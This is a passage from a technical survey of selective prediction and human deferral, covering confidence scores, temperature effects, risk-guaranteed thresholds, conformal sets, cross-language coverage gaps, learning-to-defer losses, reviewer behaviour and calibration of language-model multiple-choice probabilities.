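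The last score in the table is a version of one that Cattelan and Silva tested on 84 ImageNet classifiers. They subtract the mean from the logits, divide the results by a tunable measure of their length, and use the largest value. Top probability ranked the errors of EfficientNet-V2-XL, a very accurate classifier, so badly that its selective risk never fell below 5%, however few images it accepted. With their score, its selective risk fell to 2% at 55% coverage.

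This remedy may not suit an assistant with only a few tools. The score doesn't depend on how far a probability vector is from uniform, so (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) gets the same score as (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). With two options, every case gets the same score unless the options are exactly tied, so the system can't use the score to rank its errors.

### How temperature reorders cases

Mattei and Loureiro show that raising the temperature can only lower a case's top probability. But some top probabilities fall faster than others, so the order of two cases can change. Suppose case a has probabilities (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and case b has (0.48, 0.26, 0.26). Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, which gives (0.51, 0.49, 0.0002) for a and (0.63, 0.18, 0.18) for b. Case a had the higher top probability before the change, and b has it afterward.

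The reason is visible if we write the top probability at temperature T in terms of its ratios to the others:

1 / (1 + Σⱼ (pⱼ / p_top)^(1/T))

where the sum covers every option except the top one. With two options, the sum has a single term. The case with the smaller ratio has the higher top probability at every temperature, so the order can't change. With three options, the sum has two terms. The ratios are 0.98 and 0.02 for a, and 0.54 and 0.54 for b. At T = 1, they add up to 1.00 for a and 1.08 for b. At T = 0.5, the squared ratios add up to 0.96 and 0.59. The order changes at a temperature of about 0.87.

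The same example works in reverse for an overconfident model. If its vectors are (0.51, 0.49, 0.0002) and (0.63, 0.18, 0.18), a correction with T = 2 turns them into a and b. Judged by top probability, b was much safer before the correction, and a is slightly safer afterwards. By contrast, temperature divides every log-ratio and every Aitchison norm by T, so it never changes how either score ranks the cases.

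*Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with three images and four classes. Images A, B and C have top probabilities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.38, so they rank in that order. Changing the temperature changes the ranking to B, A, C at 0.3 and to A, C, B at 3.

Rabanser and Papernot consider such swaps rare because they require finely tuned logits. That seems too strong, since a pair swaps whenever its crossing point lies between 1 and the fitted temperature. The overall effect seems small when every case has the same options, but swaps should be more common when the number of options varies. In the earlier example with 150 options, a temperature of 2.3 lowered the top probability from 0.95 to 0.18. With two options, the same temperature would lower a top probability of 0.88 only to 0.70, so the two cases would swap places. An operator with such a mix should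 redraw the risk–coverage curve after any change of temperature.

### A score based on Fisher–Rao distance

Das and colleagues base their score on the Fisher–Rao distance from the model's probability vector to the vector that gives its top option probability 1. They tested it on viruses used in gene therapy, which can be empty or carry single-stranded or double-stranded DNA. A neural network classified the viruses from electrical signals. After training on 1,241 signals, it misclassified 52 of 310 others (16.8%).

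Correcting the probabilities reduced the errors from 52 to 51. Das and colleagues then sent the 107 cases with the lowest scores (34.5% of the total) to a person. These included 37 of the 51 errors (72.5%). The other 70 were already right. Of the 203 cases that the system kept, 14 were wrong, so its error rate fell to 6.9%. Sending half of all cases would have lowered the error rate to 3.9%, and removing every error would have required sending about 80%.

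Those are useful results, but they don't depend on the geometry. As explained earlier, the distance to the corner depends only on the top probability. The score is

R = exp(−2λ arccos √(top probability))

where λ is a positive constant. Since arccos falls as its argument rises, R always rises with the top probability. It therefore puts cases in exactly the same order. With λ = 1, the paper's cut-off of 0.4451 on R is a cut-off of 0.845 on the top probability, which is Chow's rule with an abstention cost of 0.155.

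The results of two of the paper's robustness checks follow from this formula. Das and colleagues report that four values of λ detected errors equally well, which must be true of all positive values because λ doesn't affect the order. They also report that the top probability did about as well as R, but it must do exactly as well. R always gives identical vectors the same score, so it can't distinguish an easy case from a hard one when both have the vector (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), although they present it as a way to do so.

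The correction by Das and colleagues made little difference to the ranking either. With 34.5% of cases deferred, the uncorrected probabilities caught 71.2% of the errors, temperature scaling caught 73.1%, and their correction caught 72.5%. There were about 50 errors, so the largest of these differences is about one error. Calibration would still help an operator choosing the cut-off from a known cost instead of from labelled cases.

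### Thresholds with guaranteed risk

Das and colleagues chose their cut-off to give an error rate of 5% on the training data, and got 6.9% on new data (14 errors in 203 cases). Part of the difference may be luck, since a true rate of 5% would produce 14 or more errors about one time in seven. But they also set the cut-off on the same data they used to train the network, so the error rate there probably underestimated the rate on new data.

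If the model were confidence calibrated on the new cases, the operator could work out the error rate without labels. Chow's 1970 paper shows how to calculate it from the share of cases the system rejects at each threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.89, for example, adds cases that are wrong 10% to 11% of the time. Adding up the errors in all such slices above the threshold gives the total number of errors.

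Without that assumption, the operator has to choose a threshold from labelled cases. The obvious method is to take the lowest threshold that keeps the observed error rate within the target. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, tried this on requests to a voice assistant in 51 languages. They used three typed decision interfaces, which return a probability for every option the developer lists. For each language, they fitted the threshold to a 5% error rate on a random half of 1,000 requests and checked it on the other half, where the error rate was above 5% about half the time. This is unsurprising, because the method favours thresholds whose error rate happened to be low on the first half.

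A method called Learn-then-Test corrects for that luck. For each candidate threshold, it calculates how likely it would be to see so few errors if the true error rate were just above 5%, and it accepts the threshold only if that probability is small enough. Yao and colleagues' version starts with a threshold of 0.99 and tests lower ones until one fails. If future requests resemble the labelled ones, the last threshold to pass has a true error rate of at most 5%, with at least 90% confidence. The probabilities don't have to be calibrated, because the method uses them only to rank the cases.

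The drawback is the number of labels required. A test needs 45 answered cases to pass if none are errors, because 0.95⁴⁵ is just below 0.1, and 77 if one is an error. Testing 50 thresholds in no particular order, with a standard correction for the number of tests, would raise the error-free requirement from 45 cases to 122. Only cases that score above the threshold count, so an operator needs many more labels in total.

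| Labels per language | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 0% | 0.2% | 4% |
| 150 | 2% | 30% | 27% |
| 300 | 11% | 63% | 55% |
| 500 | 18% | 87% | 78% |

The table shows how often the method found an acceptable threshold for a language, over 200 random splits of the data. When it finds none, the system has to hand over every case. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna did worst, probably because it seldom outputs 0.99, where the tests begin. The choice of starting point therefore matters, and the operator has to make it before seeing the data.

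The guarantee also no longer holds if the cases change. Rabanser and Papernot found that risk–coverage curves moved further from the perfect curve as images became more corrupted. They saw a similar problem when they tested a cancer detector on images from a hospital that had supplied none of its training data.

### Conformal sets as a trigger for asking

A conformal method returns a set of options instead of a single answer. Suppose an operator has 99 labelled messages and notes the probability that the model gave to the right option for each. The tenth lowest of these becomes the cut-off, and the set for a new message contains every option whose probability is at least that high. If the new message comes from the same source as the 99, the set contains its right option at least 90% of the time, again even if the model's probabilities are not calibrated.

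If the cut-off is 0.20, the four-tool assistant's vector (0.62, 0.25, 0.08, 0.05) gives the set {lookup, refund}, so the assistant could ask the customer which of the two they want. It might act if the set had only one tool, and hand the case to a person if the set had three or four.

The last step is the weak one. The 90% applies to all sets together, not to the sets with one option. Suppose 60% of messages get one option and the other 40% get larger sets that always contain the right answer. The guarantee would still hold if all the misses were among the single options, and the assistant would then be wrong on one in six of the messages it acts on. (Papers on conformal methods call the 90% "coverage", which is not the share of cases that the system answers.)

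Whether a set contains a single option also depends more on the runner-up's probability than on the top option's. With a cut-off of 0.20, the vector (0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15) gives one option, while (0.78, 0.22, 0, 0) gives two. If both vectors are accurate, the assistant would act on a message with a 45% chance of being wrong and ask about one with a 22% chance. Simple conformal sets like these are therefore better for choosing what to ask than for deciding when to act.

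Temperature also affects these sets. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) proves that, if a method keeps the options in order of probability, temperature can change whether the set contains the right option only when the model is wrong. When the model is right, its top option is in the set at any temperature, but the number of other options can change, which can change how many questions the system asks.

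### One threshold in 51 languages

Yao and colleagues mainly asked whether a threshold of 0.9 treats languages equally. They sent the same 1,000 requests to each interface in all 51 languages, with 59 possible intents as the options. In one example, gpt-6-luna correctly recognised a question about the time in three languages, but its top probability was 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese. With a threshold of 0.9, only the English speaker would get an automatic answer.

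| Interface | Coverage in English | Coverage in Swahili | Coverage in Javanese | English lead on requests right in both languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 59% | 36% | 27% | 11.2 points |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 75% | 41% | 47% | 11.7 points |
| Perplexity Decider | 78% | 48% | 55% | 8.6 points |

All three interfaces answered fewer requests in every other language than in English. Lower accuracy in those languages doesn't explain the whole difference, because a gap remains in the last column. That column covers only requests that the model got right in both English and the other language, averaged over the 50 other languages. In every language, at most 8.2% of the answers the interfaces gave were wrong, so the harm is mostly unnecessary deferral. With gpt-6-luna, 32% of all Swahili requests went to a person even though the model's answer was right, compared with 22% of English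 requests.

Expected calibration error (ECE) can miss this problem. For gpt-6-luna, every language's ECE was within 1.8 points of English's, and none of the differences was statistically detectable. A model can be equally well calibrated in two languages and still reach 0.9 confidence less often in one of them, because it is worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones in that language.

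Setting a separate threshold for each language doesn't close the gap between English and the other languages. When Yao and colleagues fitted each language's threshold to a 5% error rate, English coverage was 17 to 19 points above the average of the others. Lower accuracy in those languages accounts for some of the difference. Separate conformal cut-offs brought the share of sets containing the right option to 90% on average in every language. But for gpt-6-luna, they also widened the gap between English and the lowest language in the share of sets with a single option, from 30 points to 51. Part of that increase came from the interface rounding the model's probabilities to two decimals.

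Translating every request into English worked better. At the 0.9 threshold, it cut the English lead to between 0.8 and 1.4 points on requests the model got right in both languages. At the same error rate of 5%, however, English coverage was still 7 to 14 points higher than the average. Most of these requests were originally translated from English, which might have favoured the English versions. But the gap was even larger, 25 to 33 points, for 622 requests that native speakers of 16 African languages had written and people had then translated into English.

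The threshold that was too cautious for Swahili voice requests was far too permissive on a different task, judging how one sentence relates to another. On that task, gpt-6-luna's answers scored above 0.9 were wrong 29% of the time in Urdu, the worst language. An operator therefore needs to measure coverage and selective risk for each language and each task at the threshold the system will use.

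## Deferral to a person whose accuracy depends on the case

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every abstention. But a person who takes over the case can also be wrong, and may be much better at recognising some options than others. A support agent might spot nearly every refund request but miss most politely worded complaints.

### Comparing the model with the person

Let hₖ be the chance that the person answers correctly when option k is right. Let c be the cost of asking, measured in wrong answers, so that c = 0.05 means twenty questions cost as much as one error. If the system acts, its expected cost is 1 − max pₖ. If the person decides, option k is the truth with probability pₖ, and the person then gets it right with probability hₖ. The expected cost is therefore 1 − Σ pₖhₖ + c, and the system should defer when

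Σₖ pₖhₖ − max pₖ > c

Suppose there are three options, the person's accuracy h is (0.90, 0.95, 0.10) when the correct option is the first, second or third, and the penalty for asking is close to zero. For the vector (0.6, 0.4, 0), the person's expected accuracy is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.92, which is above the top probability of 0.6, so the system should defer. For (0.6, 0, 0.4), the top probability is still 0.6, but the person's expected accuracy is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.58, so the system should keep the case.

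If h is the same for every option, the rule reduces to deferring when the top probability is below a threshold, h − c. The other probabilities matter only to the extent that h varies between options. In one experiment described below, the human annotators were right on 91.0% of cat photographs and 97.8% of horse photographs. If their accuracy on every other option fell between those two figures, a threshold would perform almost as well as the full rule.

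In a cost matrix, deferral is a row whose entries are 1 − hₖ + c, so the relevant requirement is decision calibration. Confidence and top-label calibration are too weak because a model can satisfy both while swapping the last two probabilities, as in the earlier three-tool example. If the two vectors above are equally common, that swap lowers the system's accuracy from 76% to 59%. Overconfidence can also make asking the person look less useful than it is. If the model outputs (0.9, 0.1, 0) when the true proportions are (0.6, 0.4, 0), the estimated gain from deferring is 0.005, but the true gain is 0.32.

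*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) calculates the person's accuracy differently. It multiplies the probability that option k is right by the probability that the person answers k on that input, then sums over the options. This treats the answer and the truth as independent once the input is known, so the sum can't exceed the top probability. Suppose two options are equally likely, and the person can phone the customer and is always right. The paper's sum gives 0.5, while Σ pₖhₖ gives 1. A person can beat the best possible model only by knowing something that the model's input leaves out, and hₖ can account for that knowledge.

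### Training the model and the deferral rule together

The rule above adds a person to a finished model. Another approach, which Madras and colleagues named "learning to defer" in 2018, takes the person into account during training. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give a network K + 1 outputs, one for each option and one for deferral, and apply softmax to all of them. If y is the right option, m is the person's answer and q is the softmax output, the loss on a training case is

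−log q_y − [m = y] log q_defer

where [m = y] is 1 if the person was right and 0 otherwise. The first term is ordinary log loss, and the second rewards deferral only when the person was right. After training, the system defers if the deferral output is the largest. Mozannar and Sontag prove that, with no limits on data or on the network, minimising this loss leads to the best possible deferral rule.

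Training the classifier and the deferral rule together lets a limited model concentrate on cases that the person gets wrong, and it needs only one network. In a test on CIFAR-10, a simulated person was perfect on five of the ten classes and guessed on the rest. With 2,000 training images, the joint method was right 70.1% of the time, compared with 62.3% for two separately trained networks, one predicting the class and the other predicting whether the person would be right. With the full training set, the joint method's advantage, averaged across several simulated people, was only about one percentage point.

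Mozannar and Sontag also used real annotators' answers, which they had for 5,000 training images. The joint system was right on 96.3% of test images and the separate networks on 95.1%. An average annotator working alone was right on 95.2%, so the separate networks saved a lot of human work but didn't improve on the annotator's accuracy.

### Why softmax misjudges the person

Let a be the person's chance of being right on a given input. Averaged over the possible answers, the loss puts a weight of pₖ on the output for option k and a weight of a on the deferral output. These weights add up to 1 + a, but softmax outputs must add up to 1, so the best outputs are

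qₖ = pₖ / (1 + a) and q_defer = a / (1 + a)

For the vector (0.6, 0.4, 0) and a = 0.92, the outputs are 0.31, 0.21, 0 and 0.48, where the last is the deferral output. Dividing the deferral output by one minus itself recovers the person's accuracy, since 0.48 / 0.52 is 0.92. But this division magnifies errors in the output. A deferral output of 0.50 gives an accuracy of 1.00, and 0.55 gives 1.22, which isn't a probability.

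In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) found that the estimated probability of the person being correct exceeded 1 for 39.4% of CIFAR-10 test images, although their simulated person was never more than 75% likely to be right. Replacing those estimates with 1 left an ECE of 7.6%. Using the deferral output as the estimate was worse, with an ECE of about 37% in another test, because that output should ideally be only 0.5 for a person who is always right.

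An impossible estimate of the person's accuracy doesn't by itself change whether the model or the person decides, because that depends only on which output is largest. The size of the estimate matters when consulting the person takes time or money, when reviewers are scarce, or when someone wants to know the risk of error in the deferred cases.

Verma and Nalisnick replace the softmax with K + 1 separate yes/no forecasts. Each option's output estimates the probability that the option is right, and the deferral output estimates the probability that the person is right. Each score g passes through the logistic function 1 / (1 + e^(−g)), so no estimate can exceed 1. This change lowered the ECE from 7.6% to 3.0%. On skin images, the distance between the distributions of predicted and true error rates fell from 26.7 to 8.0, though that test replaced the person with another neural network that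 also saw details about the patient.

The drawback is that the options' probabilities no longer have to sum to one. A model could return 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, which is not a probability vector, so we can't properly use it in the sum Σ pₖhₖ or with a cost matrix. Verma and Nalisnick accept this because they consider calibrating the whole vector nearly impossible.

Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, show that softmax was not the cause. They prove that the problem affects any loss of this form that treats deferral as interchangeable with the options. Options compete, since one becomes less probable as another becomes more so, but a person can be reliable whichever option is right. Their asymmetric version applies ordinary softmax to the K options alone and estimates the person's accuracy as

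e^(g_defer) / (e^(g_defer) + Σₖ e^(gₖ) − maxₖ e^(gₖ))

The denominator leaves out the top option. If the exponentials of the option scores are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the exponential of the deferral score is 4.6, the estimate is 4.6 / (4.6 + 0.4), or 0.92. The estimate can't exceed 1, and it is above the top option's probability exactly when the deferral score is the highest.

Cao and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-16H. For CIFAR-100, they simulated a person who was right 75% of the time on 60 of the classes and guessed on the others. ImageNet-16H is a set of distorted photographs that people had labelled.

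| Data and method | ECE of the person's estimated accuracy | Share deferred | System error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, softmax | 18.7% | 40% | 24.1% |
| CIFAR-100, one-versus-all | 6.1% | 20% | 22.8% |
| CIFAR-100, asymmetric softmax | 5.6% | 7% | 22.5% |
| ImageNet-16H, softmax | 22.9% | 74% | 15.1% |
| ImageNet-16H, one-versus-all | 11.6% | 78% | 14.2% |
| ImageNet-16H, asymmetric softmax | 8.1% | 61% | 12.6% |

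The largest practical difference is in workload. On CIFAR-100, the person received about five times as many images with ordinary softmax as with the asymmetric version, and the system still made slightly more errors. With real human labels, even the best estimates of the person's accuracy had an ECE of 8%, which is too large to decide cases where the expected gain from asking the person is only a few percentage points.

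### Several reviewers with limited time

With several reviewers, the system should send a case to the reviewer most likely to be right, unless the model's top probability is higher. The original softmax loss can be extended to several reviewers by adding a term for each one who was right. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* that, with this loss, adding an exact copy of a reviewer changes the network's ideal outputs, even though the copy offers nothing new. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with simulated reviewers whose abilities overlapped.

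| Method | System accuracy, 8 reviewers | System accuracy, 32 reviewers | Model's own accuracy, 32 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 81.5% | 71.2% | 87.2% |
| Asymmetric softmax | 86.0% | 78.3% | 68.0% |
| One-versus-all | 90.1% | 88.0% | 84.4% |
| Separate outputs | 91.8% | 91.9% | 90.8% |
| No deferral | 91.0% | 90.8% | 90.8% |

The asymmetric repair fails here because its estimate of each reviewer's accuracy also depends on the options' scores. Errors in estimating the reviewers' accuracy therefore distort the model's own predictions, and the distortion grows with the number of reviewers. Montreuil and colleagues instead use an ordinary softmax for the options and a separate logistic output for each reviewer. Their method did best in this test, and it returns a proper probability vector, which an operator can recalibrate or combine with a cost matrix.

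With real annotators, the advantage was much smaller. The separate outputs gave a system accuracy of 96.2%, compared with 95.3% to 96.0% for the other three deferral methods in the table. But the annotator behind each "reviewer" changed from image to image, so no method could learn one person's strengths.

If reviewers can take only a limited number of cases, the system should give them those with the largest expected gain, Σ pₖhₖ − max pₖ. These may not be the cases where the model is least confident. With h = (0.90, 0.95, 0.10), the gain is zero for (0.5, 0, 0.5) but 0.16 for (0.75, 0.25, 0), where the model is more confident. Calibration matters more here than for simple abstention, because ranking cases by top probability requires only that their order be right. The gain compares the model's probabilities with a person's measured accuracy, so both must be on the same scale.

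Recent work also lets the cost of asking and the person's accuracy change over time. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), the cost depends on how busy the experts are, and the system learns from delayed feedback on deferred cases only. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) learns what each agent is good at while keeping each one within its own long-run capacity limit. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) makes the person's accuracy depend on how many cases they have already handled, so a reviewer's h could be lower at the end of a shift than at the start. It also sets a minimum and a maximum workload.

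### Estimating h from few labels

To estimate hₖ, an operator needs cases with both a known right answer and the person's independent answer. With 50 such cases for an option and a true h of 0.90, the estimate has a standard error of 0.04. Rare options have fewer cases, so their h is harder to estimate. In the three-option example, the system keeps the case (0.6, 0, 0.4) because h₃ is 0.10. If h₃ were 0.20, the person's expected accuracy would be 0.62 and the system should defer. With ten labelled cases of the third option, one more correct answer from the person would raise the estimate of h₃ from 0.10 to 0.20.

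If some mistakes are worse than others, the operator also needs to know which wrong answers the person gives. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (2021) tabulates the person's answers against the right ones, then uses Bayes' rule to combine the person's answer with the model's probabilities. On the most distorted ImageNet-16H photographs, calibrating one model with ten data points lowered its ECE from 12.0% to 6.8%, and using 5,000 lowered it to 6.5%. The combined prediction had an ECE of 11.0% before calibration, 11.3% with ten points and 8.0% with 5,000. Ten points may be enough to fit a temperature but too few to describe a person's mistakes over 16 options.

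A better-calibrated vector makes it easier to judge how much an error in hₖ matters, though it can't correct the error. The rule multiplies hₖ by pₖ, so if an option really has a probability of 0.01, a very poor estimate of its h changes the estimate of the person's expected accuracy by less than 0.01.

More labels don't help if the person's accuracy depends on something missing from the system's input. Suppose a doctor is right 95% of the time about patients she knows and 55% of the time about strangers, the two groups are equally common, and the model's input doesn't show which group a patient is in. If the model's top probability is a well-calibrated 0.70, the system should always defer, because the doctor's average accuracy is 75%. Deferring only the patients she knows would raise accuracy to 82.5%. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that no deferral rule based only on the available input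 can eliminate this kind of loss. In this example, the simplest remedy is to ask the doctor whether she knows the patient.

### What the person sees

Measurements of h usually come from people working alone, but a reviewer who receives a deferred case may know that a model has already processed it. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people whether there was an animal in wildlife photographs that a model had deferred. They were right 58.4% of the time with no information about the model, and 61.9% when told only that it had deferred. Showing the model's prediction lowered accuracy on average. Showing the prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 points on photographs that the model got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it got wrong.

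The researchers had chosen the photographs so that the model was right on exactly half of them. If those two effects stayed the same for other mixes, showing the prediction would help only if the model was right on more than 63% of the deferred cases. The operator could use a calibrated top probability to judge whether it was. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes a related experiment by Noti and Chen on predicting defendants' behavior before trial. Showing people a risk score only when it was likely to be more accurate than their own first estimate worked better than always showing it.

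Telling a person that a model has deferred can itself do harm. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes that can occur together. The table covers the diagnoses for which the system would withhold its prediction. About 89% of those predictions were wrong.

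| | Treatment accuracy | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 42% | 41% |

The fall from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant, but the increase in missed treatments was. The clinicians could still see the model's predictions for the patient's other possible diagnoses, and Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may have taken a deferral to mean that the condition was absent. All the clinicians had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean this.

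In the deferral rule, h for "needs treatment" fell from 0.69 to 0.58, while h for "does not need it" barely changed. Suppose a model gives treatment a probability of 0.65. With the first values of h, the clinician's expected accuracy is 0.66, so the system should defer if asking is free. With the second values, it is 0.58, so the system should keep the case. Calibrating the model can't reveal this change, so the operator has to measure h with reviewers who see the same screen and messages they will see in use. Displaying better-calibrated confidence may not help the reviewers. Nalisnick and colleagues cite one study in which it made no difference and another in which people did better with deliberately distorted confidence.

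### Harder cases for reviewers

Deferred cases are usually harder than average for people too. In the study by Bondi and colleagues, individual volunteers had earlier been right on 96.1% of a broader set of wildlife photographs, compared with 58.4% of the deferred ones. The comparison is rough because the people were different and the photographs were specially selected. Among the deferred photographs, participants who didn't see the model's prediction were right on 66.3% of those the model got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong. The results of Mozannar and Sontag imply a smaller drop, from 95.2% on all images to about 93% on deferred ones.

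A calibrated vector accounts for part of this problem. If reviewers do worse because the deferred photographs include more cats, which they find difficult, the sum Σ pₖhₖ already reflects that. If the deferred cats are also blurrier than other cats, reviewers identify them less accurately than they identify cats overall, and the sum overestimates reviewers' accuracy even with perfect probabilities. Suppose an operator believes reviewers are right 96% of the time and defers cases with a calibrated top probability of 0.80. If reviewers are right on only 60% of those cases, deferral doubles the error rate on them from 20% to 40%.

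Combining the two predictions has the same problem. Suppose the model correctly gives two options 0.6 and 0.4, and a person who is right 90% of the time on average picks the first. Bayes' rule raises that option's probability to 0.93. But if the person saw the same blurry photograph as the model and knew nothing more, the correct probability is still 0.6. When Nalisnick and colleagues varied a model's temperature on ImageNet-16H, the best-calibrated version never gave the best combined prediction.

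An operator therefore needs to measure reviewers' accuracy on deferred cases separately for different ranges of the model's probabilities. Reviewers should also get a small random sample of the cases that the system would normally keep. Otherwise the operator can't tell whether reviewers would have done better than the model on those cases.

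## Multiple-choice answers from language models

Every rule for abstaining or deferring starts from a probability vector over the options, but a general-purpose language model returns a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software has to turn those into one number per option. It can use the probabilities of the option letters, the probabilities of the option texts, percentages that the model writes out, or the frequencies of answers over repeated samples. These four methods can give very different vectors for the same question.

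### Letters and texts

The usual method labels the options A to D, takes the model's probability that each letter is the next token, and rescales the four probabilities to sum to one. Suppose the four-tool assistant gives A 0.31, B 0.125, C 0.04 and D 0.025. Rescaling gives the familiar (0.62, 0.25, 0.08, 0.05). But the letters have only half of the total probability. The other half is on tokens such as "Certainly", and the vector doesn't reflect the answers that would follow them.

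Some interfaces return only the most probable tokens. If D is not among them, a complaint gets a probability of zero, and the log loss is infinite whenever a complaint is the right answer. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) looked for "yes" and "no" among the 100 most probable tokens of Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model. The two words together usually had about 98% of the probability for simple statements, but less than 80% in three out of ten cases for statements of the form "X or Y".

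A model may also favour a letter or position regardless of which option appears there. If it doubles the odds of whatever is labelled A, two options whose probabilities should be 0.8 and 0.2 get 0.89 and 0.11 in one order, and 0.67 and 0.33 in the other. Averaging the probabilities over the two orders gives 0.78 for the first option. Averaging their logarithms and applying softmax gives exactly 0.8, because each option's odds are doubled once. With K options, this takes K calls, one for each rotation of the list.

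Scoring the option texts avoids relying on option letters, but the scores then depend on how each option is worded. Suppose the assistant would write "refund", "money back" or "reimbursement" with probability 0.2 each, "complaint" with 0.3 and "lookup" with 0.1. If "refund" is the only one of the three refund wordings on the list, "complaint" scores higher, 0.3 to 0.2, although the three wordings total 0.6, twice the probability of "complaint".

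An option's length also affects its score, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A one-token option at 0.2 scores higher than a four-token option whose tokens have 0.6 each, because 0.6⁴ is 0.13. With the geometric mean per token, the longer option scores higher, at 0.6 against 0.2. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) build their vectors from a per-token measure of this kind in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*. Averaging per token removes the penalty on long options, but it also applies a different temperature to each option, so the results are not guaranteed to behave like probabilities.

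### Percentages and samples

The probabilities that language models state cluster on round numbers. When Li and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B for probabilities on 960 yes/no questions, it used only eight values, and 0.95 and 0.05 made up 70% of the answers. Raising a deferral threshold from 0.91 to 0.94 may therefore change nothing, while raising it from 0.95 to 0.96 could send most cases to a person.

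A model's probabilities can be estimated by sampling, which means asking it the same question many times and counting the answers. With few samples, the share of the most frequent answer exaggerates the model's confidence. If a model gives two options 0.5 each, the more frequent one takes 62% of ten samples on average, and 56% of fifty. A rare option is often missing from all fifty, so sampling is a poor way to check for an answer that is unlikely but dangerous.

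The sampling temperature also changes the vector. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, sample at a temperature of 0.5, which turns single-token probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.69 and 0.31. They also point out that the variation between samples comes from random decoding, so the whole method assumes that this variation coincides with uncertainty about the answer. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, treat samples that don't match a specified distribution as a separate type of miscalibration from confidence that doesn't match correctness.

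### What post-training does to letter probabilities

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) found that T5 and similar models answered well, but that their probabilities for candidate answers were a poor guide to accuracy. By contrast, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reported that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in the right format. These were pretrained, or base, models, which had learned only to predict text.

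Companies then train such models further, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. A short experiment in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* found that RLHF models looked very miscalibrated, but that a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on several tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives average exam scores of 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after. The same report found that calibration got worse, as Matta and colleagues recount.

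Rewarding a model for right answers encourages overconfidence even when the reward is accurate. Suppose option A is right 60% of the time and B 40%. Log loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6. If the model instead earns a point for each right answer and picks A with probability p, it earns 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) on average, which is highest when p is 1. Benchmarks also encourage overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most of them score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing at random among four options scores a quarter of a point more on average than abstaining.

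The pattern still holds for recent open models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares base and instruction-tuned versions of six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions. It tests the tuned versions with and without the chat template, the markup that separates a user's messages from the model's. The table averages the results over the six models.

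| Version | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.153 |
| Tuned, no chat template | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.217 |
| Tuned, with chat template | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.232 |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe these as Brier scores over all four letters, but at least one of them can't be. With the chat template, Gemma 3 4B was right 58% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.42. A model with that accuracy can't score above about 0.32 when the score is averaged over four letters, but it would score 0.42 on the top answer alone if it were almost always certain. If all the figures are for the top answer, tuning made the probabilities much worse. With the chat template, four of the six tuned models would have had a better Brier score if they had reported their own overall accuracy on every question, and the average over all six would have been 0.191 instead of 0.232.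 The base models averaged 0.153, much better than the 0.207 they would have averaged by reporting their overall accuracy.

Other training methods and model families show similar effects. *DiCal* (2026) found Llama-3.1-8B well calibrated on MMLU before post-training and overconfident after it. In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), rephrasing a question affected Llama 2's sampled answers more in the chat version than in the base version. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with rewards for verifiably correct answers, and the model's calibration error on a mathematics competition rose from 0.312 to 0.362. This evidence is weaker because the competition has only 30 problems.

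Tuning on example answers, without any reward, can also worsen calibration. Huang and colleagues tuned Gemma2-2B on one set of instructions, and its ECE on four-option questions in 42 languages rose from 0.051 to 0.317. With label smoothing, which trains the model towards slightly less than full certainty in each token, its ECE after tuning was 0.044 and its accuracy was almost the same. But tuning lowered Mistral-7B's ECE from 0.150 to about 0.13 on a test with up to ten options in 29 languages. A base model's good calibration on four-option questions may not extend to questions with more options.

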